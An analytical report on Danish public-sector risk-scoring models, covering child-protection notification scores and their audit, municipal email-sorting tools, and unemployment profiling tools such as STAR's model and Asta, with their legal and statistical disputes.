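Many of the social workers found that they could not use the score because they could not tell which facts the model had weighed and which it lacked. They also said that they assess whether the child is safe now and what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help, and one number could not cover both.

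The families had not been told that their data was being used. In May 2020 the team began a data protection risk assessment, which concluded that the families' consent was not required but that they should have been informed. The team then notified them and committed to deleting their data by the end of March 2021.

### The audit

Public criticism began before anyone outside the team had examined the formula. In January 2020 the technology magazine *Version2* called the project the ghost of the Gladsaxe model, and one professor later called the plan to test it irresponsible. In 2021 another magazine, with the help of a science student, found that the formula gave older children higher scores. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara published the most thorough examination in June 2024.

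They obtained the model's structure and coefficients through a freedom of information request, and the project's lead researcher explained some training steps by email. The project team declined their requests for the code, the evaluation results and a draft article on the next version. Without the training data, they could not measure how often the model was right, so they computed scores for hypothetical children, changing one input at a time.

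A 17-year-old with no notifications scored 8. A 12-year-old with one notification, such as for skipping school, scored 7. A newborn reported because of the parents' substance abuse scored 6. Every child over 13 scored at least 6 on age alone. In the formula, being 13 adds about as much to the raw score as a report of physical or sexual abuse.

The 17-year-old is an artificial case, since the team meant the tool only for children with a notification. But Hansen and colleagues may have made the model look better than it was in the newborn's case. They counted the new notification among the earlier ones, but the two-year-old's score of 1 in the pilot suggests that the model did not. If so, the newborn's score would be 4.

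The audit attributes the model's low risk scores for infants mainly to the data. Municipalities receive more notifications about older children and place more of them outside the home, and small children are less able to tell anyone what is happening to them. The model therefore learned which children the authorities act on. Scoring infants low is probably the most damaging flaw the audit found, because the tool was meant to catch overlooked children.

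Their criticism of the outcome is also serious, though part of it stems from missing documents. They could not tell whether a place in a youth club counted as a sign of maltreatment, since section 52 covers such offers. Poul Schmith's description mentions only serious measures, which suggests that such a place did not count. The wider problem is still that caseworkers decide on placements and preventive measures, so a high score could prompt the decision that would later seem to confirm the score. Families who can pay for help privately never enter the data, and Hansen and colleagues found that poorer municipalities start more preventive measures (a rank correlation of 0.48).

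They were also concerned that the model used severe notifications both as inputs and as part of the outcome. This would invalidate the model if the same notification counted twice. The weights suggest that it did not, because double counting would have made a notification about abuse raise the raw score by almost 1, rather than by 0.15. The model seems to have used one severe notification to predict another. This is statistically legitimate, but it means the model partly predicts how often people report a child.

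Hansen and colleagues also found information leakage, which occurs when information from the test data enters a model's training. The model's developers had standardised the variables before separating the training and test data. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which methodological errors inflated the AUC by up to 0.35 points, and expect the real accuracy to be below the reported 74.9%. They could not measure the effect here, but it was probably tiny. In a sample of 120,000, the mean and standard deviation of a variable hardly depend on whether the test records are included, and rescaling the inputs does not change the predictions of an ordinary regression.

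They also estimated from public statistics that about 70% of the children in the data had the outcome, and argued that this imbalance makes the AUC misleading. The formula suggests a much lower share, about 12%, because the constant in a regression on standardised inputs is close to the average outcome. An AUC also has the same meaning whatever share of the children had the outcome.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that no local authority should use this model or others built and validated in the same way. Their findings on age are enough to justify that advice for the version they examined. However, they overstate the model's role when they write that Danish child protection had adopted it, since no caseworker ever used it in an open case. Its developers had also replaced it by 2024.

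### The developers' answer and their later model

The team joined the media debate and stressed that it wanted to be open about a difficult subject. Its more substantial response was a new model. *Ethical considerations in relation to ‘Focus on Notifications’* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and Villumsen, 2021) reported an AUC of about 84%. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024), published one month after the audit, gave the fullest account.

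The new model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within four months. The data cover 173,044 notifications about 90,644 children from April 2016 to December 2017. The team trained the model on about 70% of the notifications and tested it on the rest, keeping all notifications about the same child in the same set. The inputs include the type and source of the notification, the child's history with the authorities and facts about parents, siblings and household. The best method was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It reached an AUC of 85.9%, compared with 83.9% for a plain logistic regression.

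The two-point gain came from a model with hundreds of trees, which a caseworker cannot follow. To compensate, the team planned to provide a sheet listing every input and a ranking of those that had raised or lowered the score. Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*, concede that research has yet to show how well such explanations work in practice.

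Rosholm and colleagues also tried a much larger set of register data that caseworkers cannot see, but it raised the AUC only slightly, to just over 87%. They conclude that caseworkers already have most of the information they need. Joining more registers, as Gladsaxe intended, would therefore add little for children who have been reported. The study did not include children nobody has reported, so it does not settle the question for them.

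Even with an AUC of 86%, most children with high scores are not removed. The authorities removed the child within four months in 3.6% of the cases, so even if a model ranked every child perfectly, at most 36 of every 100 children with a score of 10 would be removed. The developers reply that removal only stands in for a wider range of harm. High-scoring children also had more mental illness, criminal charges and school absence, on average, than low-scoring ones, which makes it credible that the score captures hardship in general. Rosholm and colleagues themselves say that they cannot claim to predict maltreatment.

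Their main argument for using the model is that it could catch missed cases. Among notifications where the municipality did nothing during the four-month investigation period, 15.2% led to an intervention shortly afterwards. More than 60% of these cases were in the top fifth of the model's risk scores, three times as many as expected by chance. Caseworkers might have looked again if they had seen the scores. But a later intervention does not prove that the first decision was wrong, since a family's situation can get worse. The 60% figure also doesn't count the high-scoring families who needed nothing but whom the municipality would have looked at again.

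Villumsen and colleagues call age the most important problem they identified. They addressed it by ranking each child only against reported children of the same age. According to TrygFondens Børneforskningscenter's *Projektbeskrivelse for forskningsprojektet Underretninger i fokus* (2023), a score of 10 now means that the child is in the top tenth of its age group. This removes the pattern Hansen and colleagues found, but caseworkers would need to know that a 10 no longer means the same probability of removal at every age. Most removals happen shortly after birth or in the teenage years, so a seven-year-old with a 10 will usually be less likely to be removed than a newborn with the same score.

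The team also left out sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. It had found that caseworkers were much less likely to remove children from well-off families than other children with the same risk score. Leaving out socioeconomic status ensures that two otherwise identical cases get the same score, but the bias can still enter through the outcome and through earlier interventions. Villumsen and colleagues acknowledge such indirect effects for ethnicity. They also mention that the difference in removals may arise because well-off families have relatives and friends who make it safer for the child to stay.

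Villumsen and colleagues argue that researchers can make model-building more open than technology companies do. The 2024 articles support this claim, since other researchers can now criticise the new model in detail. The claim is harder to reconcile with the team's refusal to show the auditors the code and test results of a model it had already tried on 208 real cases.

### The legal dispute

In February 2020 the legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and the lawyer Catrine Søndergaard Byrne, among others, told the team that it had skipped necessary legal analyses. The team suspended everything except work on the statistical model and commissioned Poul Schmith to examine the law.

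The firm gave its approval on 11 March 2021. It found that the researchers could rely on the rules for scientific studies of significant importance to society, and that the municipalities could rely on their existing legal basis for handling notifications. In its view, a municipality's choice of IT system did not affect that basis. The conclusion covered both a trial and permanent use. The Danish Data Protection Agency takes a stricter view of AI.

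In the summer of 2021 a scholar of social and administrative law, whom Ratner and Schrøder do not name, attacked the approval in the press. Under Danish administrative law an authority must gather enough information to decide a case correctly, but no more than it needs. In an older case the parliamentary ombudsman criticised an office for asking a taxpayer for three months of income records to decide on legal aid, when it should have known that it would refuse the application for another reason. A caseworker is supposed to judge which facts each case needs, but a model retrieves the same facts every time, even for a notification that a human reader could dismiss at once. Danish lawyers call gathering too much information *overbelysning*, or shedding too much light on a case.

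Poul Schmith's *Notat om mulig ”overbelysning” af sager som følge af anvendelse af Beslutningsstøtten* (2022) rejected the objection. The firm argued that the law has no separate, lighter first stage, because a municipality must assess every notification to find out whether the child needs support. It added that the model used only information the municipality already held, and that the threshold for looking at a file is lower when somebody has been worried enough to send a notification. The firm also found it unclear how a caseworker could dismiss a notification as groundless without checking for earlier notifications or placements.

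This argument is persuasive for the nine inputs of the first model, most of which a careful caseworker would look up anyway. It is less persuasive for the later model, which also uses facts about parents, siblings and household. The firm noted that nobody had yet put the criticism to it in writing, and that a more specific version might change its view. It also said that a separate law would give the tool a safer legal basis.

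The published memo is dated 20 June 2022, although Ratner and Schrøder place the second approval in March. The team gave up testing on real cases that same June. VIA University College's *Notat om ændringer i projekt Underretninger i fokus* (2022) cites the remaining doubt and a principle of caution. It also explains that the team would have had to finish the test before a new Children's Act, then expected in April 2023, and could not settle the legal question in time.

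The project manager gave Ratner and Schrøder another reason for stopping. Others in the field disagreed with the state attorney's favourable legal opinion, and the team knew that it would face even more criticism if it relied on that approval alone. "We do not wish to be in that position again," the manager said.

The team turned to surveys and workshops in which caseworkers would try the tool on fictional cases, and extended the project to the end of 2024. It also tried to distance itself from the wider debate by maintaining in its 2023 project description that the tool was not artificial intelligence, because it did not update itself. Two years earlier the developers had called it at least partly an AI system. The EU AI Act can cover systems that do not keep learning after release, so the 2023 argument would not exempt the tool.

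### Two tools for sorting emails

Two municipalities, which Ratner and Schrøder call X and Y, started their own projects in 2019. Both had followed the dispute over Gladsaxe. X received about 7,000 notifications a year and wanted a model to read the incoming emails and mark those that needed an acute response, so that caseworkers could deal with them first. X and its press office prepared answers to the critical questions they expected. Its managers emphasised that the tool sorted text and did not profile citizens.

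X had planned to show caseworkers the model's labels while they set priorities. It dropped the plan when critics of Notifications in Focus warned of automation bias, the tendency to adopt a computer's answer without thinking. Instead, X ran the model as a "shadow process", in which it classified the real emails but caseworkers saw the results only at weekly meetings, after ranking the notifications themselves.

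Shadow running is a sensible way to test a model, because staff can compare its labels with their own without exposing any child to its mistakes. In X, the test showed that the model was not good enough. The final evaluation found that its accuracy was rather low and that caseworkers had little trust in it. The municipality nevertheless kept the model running in the background, to retain the skills in its IT department and the option of developing the model further.

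Y was even more cautious. Its project manager wanted to avoid merging data from different departments and predicting what would happen to citizens, which she regarded as the others' mistakes. The tool searched a shared inbox for notifications and marked emails containing words that suggested urgency. The municipality named it "Naomi Notifications" and presented it to staff as a new colleague, at first more like an intern. A group of administrative caseworkers was to check its work closely for three months.

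The evaluation found no sign that the tool had changed the work. The caseworkers saw it as a search function, like the one in a word processor, and gave little of the feedback that was meant to improve it. A ruling by the EU Court of Justice on transfers of personal data to the United States then cast doubt on the Microsoft cloud service that hosted the tool, and the municipality did not extend it to other departments. In spring 2022, after a new manager asked about the cost, which was 40,000 kroner a year, Y shut the tool down. The team had already stopped using it because it had begun to mark emails wrongly.

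### Did each dispute lead to a weaker model?

Ratner and Schrøder describe these projects as a series of "ethical plateaus", meaning shifting limits on what people consider acceptable uses of a technology. In their account, each public dispute narrowed the limits, and developers gave their models less and less power, both from one project to the next and within a project. They base this on 39 interviews, 63 documents and 45 media articles. The claim can be checked against a timeline of what each model was supposed to do.

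| Period | Project | Role of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Gladsaxe | Pick out families nobody had reported (planned) |
| 2018–2019 | Notifications in Focus, pilot | Score shown after the caseworker had finished the case |
| 2019 | Municipality X | Mark urgent emails for caseworkers to read first (planned) |
| From 2019 | Municipality Y | Find and mark notifications in an inbox |
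| From 2020 | Municipality X | Labels shown at weekly meetings, after staff had set priorities |
| 2021 | Notifications in Focus, second pilot | Score shown before the caseworker decides (planned) |
| From 2022 | Notifications in Focus | Scores on fictional cases only |

The evidence that earlier disputes influenced later designs is best for the two municipalities. Managers in both cited the disputes to explain their designs, and X changed its plan in response to one. Interviewees may exaggerate a scandal's importance in hindsight, but internal documents from the time also record X's preparations for criticism.

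The account fits Notifications in Focus less well. The team began work in 2017, before the press knew about Gladsaxe, so the dispute cannot explain why it limited itself to reported children. Its plans became more ambitious during the years of criticism. In the second pilot, planned for late summer 2021, caseworkers would see the score while they assessed the notification, record it in the child's file and discuss it with the family. The new model would use more variables, and a large randomised trial would follow. The legal dispute and the deadline set by the new Children's Act stopped these plans, rather than the controversies over Gladsaxe and bias.

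Sorting emails may give a model at least as much power as scoring children. The email tools used less data and made no forecasts about a family, but a model that sets the order in which a caseworker reads notifications can delay help for a child in acute danger, and the caseworker may not notice the mistake until later. The score in the Silkeborg and Hjørring pilot could not delay help, because it came after the case was over.

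X's email tool relied on a model that was too inaccurate, and Y's was of so little use that staff stopped opening it before the new manager cancelled it. Both municipalities avoided a public scandal, so the disputes do not explain these outcomes. Caution may have contributed indirectly, because a tool that must not influence decisions has few ways to be useful. The randomised trial would have tested whether a score shown in time leads to better decisions, but no Danish municipality took part in one.

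## Profiling unemployed people, from early statistical tools to the Danish closures of 2022

Employment services have an easier prediction problem than child protection services, because long-term unemployment is simpler to measure than neglect and far more common than a child's removal from home. In the data behind the first national Danish model, 40% of unemployment spells lasted more than 26 weeks.

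The agencies also had a use for predictions. Most newly unemployed people find work without much help, and interviewing all of them in depth would be expensive. The Danish National Labour Market Authority (2005) estimated that about 1.3 million people were unemployed at some point each year, and it wanted staff to concentrate on those who would not find work without help.

### The job barometer

On 1 December 2004 the Danish employment service began using a statistical model nationwide. *A Danish Profiling System* (Rosholm, Svarer and Hammer, 2004) describes how it worked. At a person's first interview, the model estimated the probability that they would still be unemployed 26 weeks later. The caseworker saw the result as a "job barometer", a scale with areas for increased, medium and low risk, alongside the person's benefit history and a conversation guide. The economist Michael Rosholm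 later worked on Notifications in Focus.

The researchers divided almost two million spells of unemployment that began between January 1999 and June 2003 into 120 groups by region, sex, age and type of benefit, and estimated a separate model for each group. Each model calculates the rate at which people leave unemployment in a given week by multiplying a baseline for that week by exp(*xβ*), where *x* is the person's characteristics and *β* is the weights on those characteristics. The probability of remaining unemployed for 26 more weeks is then exp(−exp(*xβ*) × Λ), where Λ is the sum of the 26 weekly baselines.

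One characteristic with weight *β* therefore raises the original probability to the power exp(*β*). For insured men over 25 in Aarhus county, being an immigrant from a less developed country had a weight of −0.356, and exp(−0.356) is 0.70. If a man of Danish origin has a 40% probability of still being unemployed after 26 weeks, an otherwise identical immigrant has a probability of 0.40 to the power 0.70, or 53%. Being 55 to 59 rather than 26 to 29 had a weight of −0.624, which would raise the 40% to 61%. Origin was an input to Danish unemployment profiling 15 years before its use became controversial.

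The register the researchers used did not record education, earlier wages or work experience. As a rough substitute, they used which of 36 unemployment funds a person belonged to, since many funds recruit by trade or education. The most useful information was how much of the previous five years a person had spent on benefits.

Rosholm and colleagues compared the predictions with what had happened in about 1.5 million spells.

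| Actual outcome | Predicted short | Predicted long | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term unemployed | 752,613 | 171,291 | 923,904 |
| Long-term unemployed | 346,270 | 270,953 | 617,223 |
| All | 1,098,883 | 442,244 | 1,541,127 |

The model was right in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for a similar model in New Zealand. The researchers called this a reasonable level, and they got almost the same result when they estimated the model on half the data and tested it on the other half. But 60% of the spells were short, so predicting a short spell for everybody would have been right 60% of the time. The model flagged 44% of the people who became long-term unemployed, and 61% of the people it flagged became long-term unemployed.

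The model was most accurate for insured men aged 24 or younger, at 80%, but 80% of these men had short spells anyway. It found only 580 of the 11,768 who became long-term unemployed. The researchers had set each group's threshold to maximise the number of correct predictions, which favours flagging hardly anyone in a group where few people stay unemployed for long. An employment service that wants to help people early would accept more false positives.

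In 2006, *Statistical profiling of long-term unemployment*, by Suoniemi, Moisala and Uusitalo, presented a model they had built for Finland's Ministry of Labour. They took a sample of people who became unemployed in 1998 and checked in 2001 how long the spells had lasted. The inputs included age, gender, nationality, education, disability, the reason the last job ended and the number of days unemployed in the past three years. The model divided people into five risk groups. Spells lasted 25 days on average in the lowest group and 336 days in the highest. The gap is large, but it doesn't show how many people the model misclassified or how well it separated those in the middle.

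Neither tool lasted, and the usual explanation is that caseworkers did not trust them. This is plausible but not established. The Danish error figures would have given caseworkers reason for distrust, but those figures date from the launch and do not record how caseworkers reacted.

### STAR's national tool

A Danish employment reform in 2014 called for a new nationwide profiling tool, which STAR, the Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment, developed. The parties behind the reform suggested factors it could take into account, such as unemployment history, age, earlier employment, origin, education and the reason for unemployment. Politicians had therefore suggested origin as a criterion before any algorithm selected it.

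The fullest public description of the tool is in the case file of the Board of Equal Treatment (Ligebehandlingsnævnet, 2022), which later ruled on it. People who claimed unemployment insurance benefit registered on Jobnet.dk, where they could answer ten questions before their first interview. The questions covered education, the reason for unemployment, job search plans, possible barriers and how soon the person expected to find work.

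When a person sent in the form, the system added five facts from public registers: their age, their origin, the share of the past five years they had spent on public support, the share of the past year they had spent on unemployment benefit, and whether they had earned a wage in the past year. The model then classified them as at risk or not at risk of being unemployed for more than six months.

STAR used machine learning to build a decision tree from earlier spells of unemployment. Gladsaxe had planned to use the same kind of method for children. The tree first split people by how long they expected to take to find work. The model put anyone who expected to need more than six months in the risk group, whatever their age or work history. For those who expected to find work sooner, or did not know, it also used other facts, including origin and whether they were over 56. The model flagged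 20.4% of people.

STAR said it monitored the model's precision (the share of flags that were right) and its coverage (the share of the long-term unemployed it flagged), both overall and by sex, age and origin. With both figures, outsiders could have judged the tool as they can judge the job barometer from the 2004 table.

People who were flagged got a different receipt on the website. The Danish Data Protection Agency's *Supplerende høringssvar over forslag til lov om en aktiv beskæftigelsesindsats* (2019) reproduces its text. The receipt told them that others with similar answers or backgrounds had sometimes taken a little longer to find a job, and advised them to bring three to five vacancies they wanted to apply for. The caseworker could see the answers, the register data and the result.

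Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, examined the model in dialogue with STAR. They found that the formal documentation differed from the code used to tune the model, and that it did not consider the implications of using personal characteristics to predict employment. They also pointed to the model's reliance on people's own estimates. The estimate may well be the best predictor, since people know things about their health and motivation that registers lack. But a caseworker can get it by asking, so the model may have added little to the form.

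Sixteen job centres tried the tool from January 2016 to June 2017, and half reported that it added nothing of value to their decisions, according to *Is The Scandinavian Digitalisation Breeding Ground For Social Welfare Surveillance?* (2019), a critical article by the Danish think tank DataEthics.eu.

STAR also had a model for people on education benefit, which Denmark pays to those under 30 without a vocational or academic qualification. The model counted unemployment as long-term if it lasted at least 52 weeks without a break of seven weeks or more, according to STAR's *Beskrivelse af profilafklaring af uddannelseshjælpsmodtagere*. The agency temporarily closed the model in autumn 2019.

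### Page 212

Parliament passed a new employment act on 30 April 2019, to take effect in January 2020. Section 8(2) allows the minister to set rules on a nationwide digital "clarification and dialogue tool" for job centres and unemployment funds. Only the notes to the bill describe a statistical analysis of the risk of long-term unemployment, with age, origin, unemployment history and health among the possible inputs. The section itself does not mention profiling, statistics or algorithms.

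After the vote, Catrine Søndergaard Byrne and Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, who later challenged Notifications in Focus, came across the passage on page 212 of the notes. Motzfeldt told *Politiken* that the government was rolling out "mass-profiling of all unemployed" after a rather unsuccessful trial. The model scored only people who sent in the form, so "all" was an exaggeration, but she had good reason to ask whether members of parliament had known what they were voting for.

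DataEthics.eu found it remarkable that none of the more than 25 organisations consulted on the bill, including the Danish Data Protection Agency, had raised the issue. The agency explained why it had not in a letter of 5 July 2019. STAR had sent out about 1,000 pages, and the agency had asked which parts it should read. STAR did not point to the passages on the tool, which were missing from the draft. STAR said time pressure had forced it to start the consultation before section 8 and its notes were ready. The agency replied that it should have had the chance to comment.

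The agency found that the profiling complied with data protection law and fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the model's result was only one part of the caseworker's overall assessment. It expected STAR to evaluate the tool continuously and check that each variable was still relevant, which it considered decisive for avoiding unjustified discrimination.

The agency wrote this more than four years before the *Schufa* judgment, which held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. STAR's tool would probably not have counted as an automated decision under that test either, because most caseworkers turned out to pay little attention to the score.

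### The dispute over origin

STAR received data from the population register on the countries in which each person and their parents were born. The model used only five categories based on these countries: Danish, Western immigrant, non-Western immigrant, descendant of Western immigrants and descendant of non-Western immigrants. The Western countries were those on Statistics Denmark's list, which consisted of the EU countries and about a dozen others, such as Norway, Canada and the United States.

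In November 2019, lawyers at the Ministry of Employment concluded that these categories did not reveal ethnic origin, which EU case law connects with a shared language, culture and traditions. They also argued that the tool promoted employment and could therefore fall under an exception in the act against discrimination in the labour market. Poul Schmith, the state's attorney, concluded that the information was not sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, but did not otherwise assess the use of origin.

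The Danish Institute for Human Rights disagreed, and in June 2020 it brought a case before the Board with the *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* ("Complaint to the Board of Equal Treatment"). The main legal question was whether a category as broad as "non-Western" can amount to ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the EU Court of Justice had held that a person's country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. The Institute argued in response that STAR's definition of origin also included the parents' birthplace, and that the Court had earlier treated an employer's refusal to hire "foreigners" as direct discrimination, although that word covers many ethnic groups.

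The other disagreement was about whether being flagged helped or harmed people. STAR called the profiling positive treatment, since it was meant to bring people more help. The Institute argued that a flag could lower a caseworker's opinion of someone before they met, and could lead to more courses and interviews, which people had to attend or lose their benefit. It also objected that people could not waive their protection against discrimination by filling in a form, especially if they did not know that their origin would count.

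According to the Institute, 9.2 percentage points of the 20.4% flagged, or almost half, were people who did not expect a long spell of unemployment but were in the risk group because of their origin. STAR said that the Institute had drawn the decision tree incorrectly, because the 9.2% included people who did not know when they would find work as well as those who expected to find it within six months. The Institute's point still holds, since origin decided the outcome for both groups.

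STAR added to the confusion in January 2020, when it wrote that the model flagged immigrants from Western countries and the descendants of all immigrants but did not mention immigrants from non-Western countries. The omission was probably a mistake, because in the 2004 data people from less developed countries stayed unemployed longer than those from developed ones.

Origin did predict the length of unemployment, which is a good statistical argument for including it, but the model does not identify the cause. If employers pass over applicants with foreign names, those applicants will stay unemployed longer, and the effect of the employers' behaviour will appear in the model as a characteristic of the jobseeker. The caseworker then learns that the person is at risk of long unemployment, but not that the remedy might be to change what employers do.

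On 29 April 2022, almost three months after the model was closed, the Board ruled that using the criterion "non-Western origin" did not breach the discrimination act.

### Why STAR closed the model

In June 2021, STAR (2021) examined whether job centres used the tool as intended. Its staff interviewed caseworkers and managers in eight job centres and two unemployment funds, and eight people who had filled in the form. They had difficulty finding participants and the sample was small, but the findings matched those of the 2016 and 2017 trial.

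The minister for employment, Peter Hummelgaard, reported the results to parliament in a letter of 8 February, *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (Ministry of Employment, 2022). Few places used the tool systematically. Caseworkers mainly used the person's answers and, to a lesser extent, the risk assessment. Some people did not realise that the form was voluntary or that a model assessed them, although the website's welcome text mentioned the assessment.

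STAR considered these findings alongside the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation. A prediction is hard to call necessary if few caseworkers use it. STAR concluded that there was no professional reason to keep the statistical part, closed the model for people on unemployment benefit, and made the closure for young people permanent.

The form remained in use, and between 80,000 and 140,000 people fill it in each year. The ministry considered it useful preparation for the first interview. Section 8(2) of the 2019 act is vaguely worded and requires only a "clarification and dialogue tool", so STAR could remove the profiling without going back to parliament, even though the notes to the bill said that the tool would include a statistical analysis.

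The minister mentioned the pending discrimination case in the letter, but not as a reason for the closure. The case may have made STAR less willing to defend the model. The stated reasons are still enough to explain the closure, because an agency gains little by defending a score that caseworkers ignore.

### Asta

Some job centres had meanwhile bought their own tool, Asta, an add-on to the case management system Fasit, which the company Schultz supplied to 58 Danish job centres. Asta estimated the risk that a new claimant would stay in contact with the job centre for a long time.

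| | STAR's tool | Asta |
|---|---|---|
| Who got a score | People who sent in the form | All new claimants of unemployment benefit where the job centre had bought it |
| Inputs | Ten answers and five register variables | Up to 50 facts from the job centre's systems |
| Result | At risk or not at risk | Low, medium or high risk |
| Timing | When the person sent in the form | Weekly for the first four weeks |

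Schultz trained the model on anonymised records of earlier cases, from which it built types of people defined by combinations of characteristics. Asta compared each new claimant with these types and based its risk estimate on whether the types the claimant most resembled had had short or long cases. Unlike the Gladsaxe plan, it did not link registers from different municipal departments.

Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022) list all 50 variables in *Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige* ("Algorithms for decision support in the public sector"). Many are what a caseworker would expect, such as age, education, earlier spells of unemployment and the number of regions where the person had applied for jobs. Others are surprising, including the average time of day of the person's interviews, the number of driving licences, whether the person lived in a flat, and the longitude of their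 home.

Asta left out the five origin categories that caused STAR so much trouble, but it used whether the person was a Nordic citizen and whether the caseworkers' notes contained "interpreter" or related words. Both are likely to be closely associated with origin. Leaving out a contested variable therefore does not ensure that it has no effect on a model's predictions, and it makes any effect harder to see.

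### What caseworkers in Lyngby-Taarbæk did with the scores

Lyngby-Taarbæk, a municipality north of Copenhagen, began testing Asta in December 2020. Its job centre had previously held too few interviews, partly because of staff illness, and the managers wanted to find out faster who needed help. From May to October 2021, Flügge and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen held 16 interviews with four caseworkers and observed their work for ten hours. The job centre's managers chose the caseworkers, who read the draft of the study before the managers did.

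The caseworkers called the risk levels green, yellow and red. Under the new routine, people with a green score got a first interview after six to eight weeks, and those with a yellow or red score after four to six weeks, but staff often invited people with green scores earlier if there was room in the calendar. At the interview, the caseworker was supposed to make an overall assessment. People in the green group would normally get an online course in job search, and the others would get a personal job agent and weekly meetings.

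All four caseworkers looked at the score, but they did not always follow it. One said a red score counted for less if the person had several job interviews coming up. Another considered personality and appearance decisive for getting a job, and Asta had no information on either. If a score seemed wrong, some looked for an explanation in the person's benefit history or health record. They could not change the score, so they recorded their own choice of activity in the case notes. The managers supported their right to disagree.

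The caseworkers' main complaint was that Asta put too many people in the middle category, yellow. One estimated that it rated about 250 of every 300 new claimants yellow, and questioned how useful that was. The caseworkers also could not explain some scores, such as why Asta had rated an older woman with arthritis and dyslexia green but a carpenter with two months of unemployment yellow. Neither they nor their managers knew how often the scores were right.

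One of Asta's variables was unfair because of its timing. It counted how often people had updated their online job log, but many people learned that they had to keep one only after a couple of weeks, at a meeting with their unemployment fund. By then, the model had already scored them two or three times on a task they did not know about.

A mistaken green score also caused problems. The law required six interviews in the first six months. If someone with a green score had not found work after three months, the job centre had to fit the missing interviews into the remaining time, and the person had gone without the help they needed. The job centre did not know exactly how many people this affected.

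Flügge and colleagues found no sign that Asta weakened caseworkers' professional judgement, but they stress that they cannot say whether it influenced decisions. The evidence is limited because people who rely too much on a computer seldom notice it. Caseworkers could also disagree with the score only from the first interview onwards. Before that, it normally determined when the job centre called a person in.

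Næsborg-Andersen, Frid-Nielsen and colleagues (2021), in *Technical report data sources and data protection for algorithm development*, consider a model a minor intervention legally if it only decides which jobseeker gets a phone call first, as in Belgium. They see a larger effect if it sorts people into categories with different services, as an Austrian model would have done. Asta in Lyngby-Taarbæk fell between the two. It set the date of the first interview and suggested a service, but the caseworker made the choice.

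Næsborg-Andersen, Ullits and Hammerslev (2023), another group of legal scholars, used the same interviews to raise a different objection in *Beslutningsunderstøttende algoritmer i det offentlige* ("Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector"). Danish authorities have to give reasons for decisions that go against a person, and they argue that a caseworker who does not understand a score cannot properly explain a decision that relies on it. They add that authorities may not replace an individual assessment required by law with a fixed formula. The caseworkers said they had not done this, but the first point is convincing, since they could not always explain a yellow or red score even to the researchers.

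Schultz revised the tool after the interviews, expecting to cut the variables to 30, and said the new version could show which facts had affected a person's score. This would have met some of the complaints, although job centres would still have needed to know how often the scores were right. Comparing profiling models with caseworkers' own judgement would be even more useful, but according to the OECD, few studies have done so.

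### The 2022 opinion

In May 2022, after a question from the Socialist People's Party, STAR asked the Danish Data Protection Agency whether municipalities had a legal basis for using Asta. The agency answered two weeks later in *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022) ("Opinion on municipalities' legal basis").

It first ruled out consent, even where refusing has no consequences, because people may agree just to avoid seeming difficult. That left Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which requires a basis in national law.

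The agency wrote that harmless processing does not need a very clear legal basis, but that profiling of this kind is intrusive and needs a clearer one. It concluded that municipalities could use Asta only if national legislation provided for it, and gave section 8(2) of the employment act as an example of such a provision.

The example is odd because Section 8(2) mentions neither profiling nor prediction, and hardly anybody had noticed what it permitted before the vote. If that was clear enough, lawmakers could meet the requirement fairly easily with a brief clause backed by detailed notes. But the opinion still meant that a municipality could not introduce profiling on its own authority. The agency took a similar position in 2023 on a Copenhagen model for older people.

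The agency also said it was unclear whether Asta used health data, which would make the stricter rules of Article 9 apply. The version that the Copenhagen researchers examined had 50 variables, two of which were the number of health problems registered in the current case and in earlier ones. Unless Schultz had removed them in the revision, the stricter rules applied.

On 24 June the minister told parliament that STAR had concluded that municipalities had no direct legal basis for developing and using their own profiling tools (Ministry of Employment, *Afgørelse fra Ligebehandlingsnævnet og udtalelse fra Datatilsynet om profilafklaringsværktøjet*, 2022). STAR had asked Schultz and KL, the municipalities' association, to comply, and had informed KMD, another supplier. An executive order allowed unemployment funds to keep using profiling tools they had developed themselves if they were in a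 trial that gave them more responsibility for their members.

Within five months, Denmark had lost both its national model and its best-known municipal one. The Board's ruling and the agency's opinion came less than three weeks apart and reached opposite conclusions. STAR's model was lawful on the points regulators had examined and closed because it was of little use, while Asta lacked a legal basis.

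Municipal interest continued. In January 2023 the municipality of Syddjurs held a meeting, *Temadag om Predictive Monitoring* (2023), about a planned tool that would use job centre data to predict how long each person would be unemployed. One of the Copenhagen researchers spoke there about the experience with STAR's tool and Asta. Denmark has since adopted a new rule on AI in employment services.

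### The Swedish assessment tool

Norway and Sweden continued to profile jobseekers. In March 2025 the Norwegian welfare agency, Nav, published *Profilering av arbeidssøkere*, a report on how its profiling worked and how to improve it. The Swedish Public Employment Service had used a statistical assessment tool since the early 2010s, and gave it much more influence than STAR gave its own tool.

In 2020 the Swedish employment agency began sending jobseekers to private providers under the programme *Kundval rusta och matcha* ("customer choice: equip and match"). Its profiling tool estimated a person's chance of finding work and recommended one of three courses. People with good prospects would mostly search for jobs on their own, with digital support. Those in the middle would choose a private provider, and people far from the labour market would get more extensive help from the agency itself.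 The assessment also affected how much the agency paid providers for each jobseeker. Caseworkers could depart from the recommendation, but the agency expected them to usually follow it.

The reaction of Swedish caseworkers to the earlier version was known in Denmark before STAR finished its tool. STAR had asked the research institute KORA (2015) to study profiling tools abroad. According to the summary in VIVE's *Profilering af ledige*, Swedish caseworkers in particular felt they had lost autonomy. There was less resistance in Australia and Ireland, where a statistical model did the profiling alone, possibly because the profiling was separate from the caseworkers' own work. Caseworkers in Sweden and Germany were also better educated and had a stronger background in social work, which seemed to affect how useful they found the tools.

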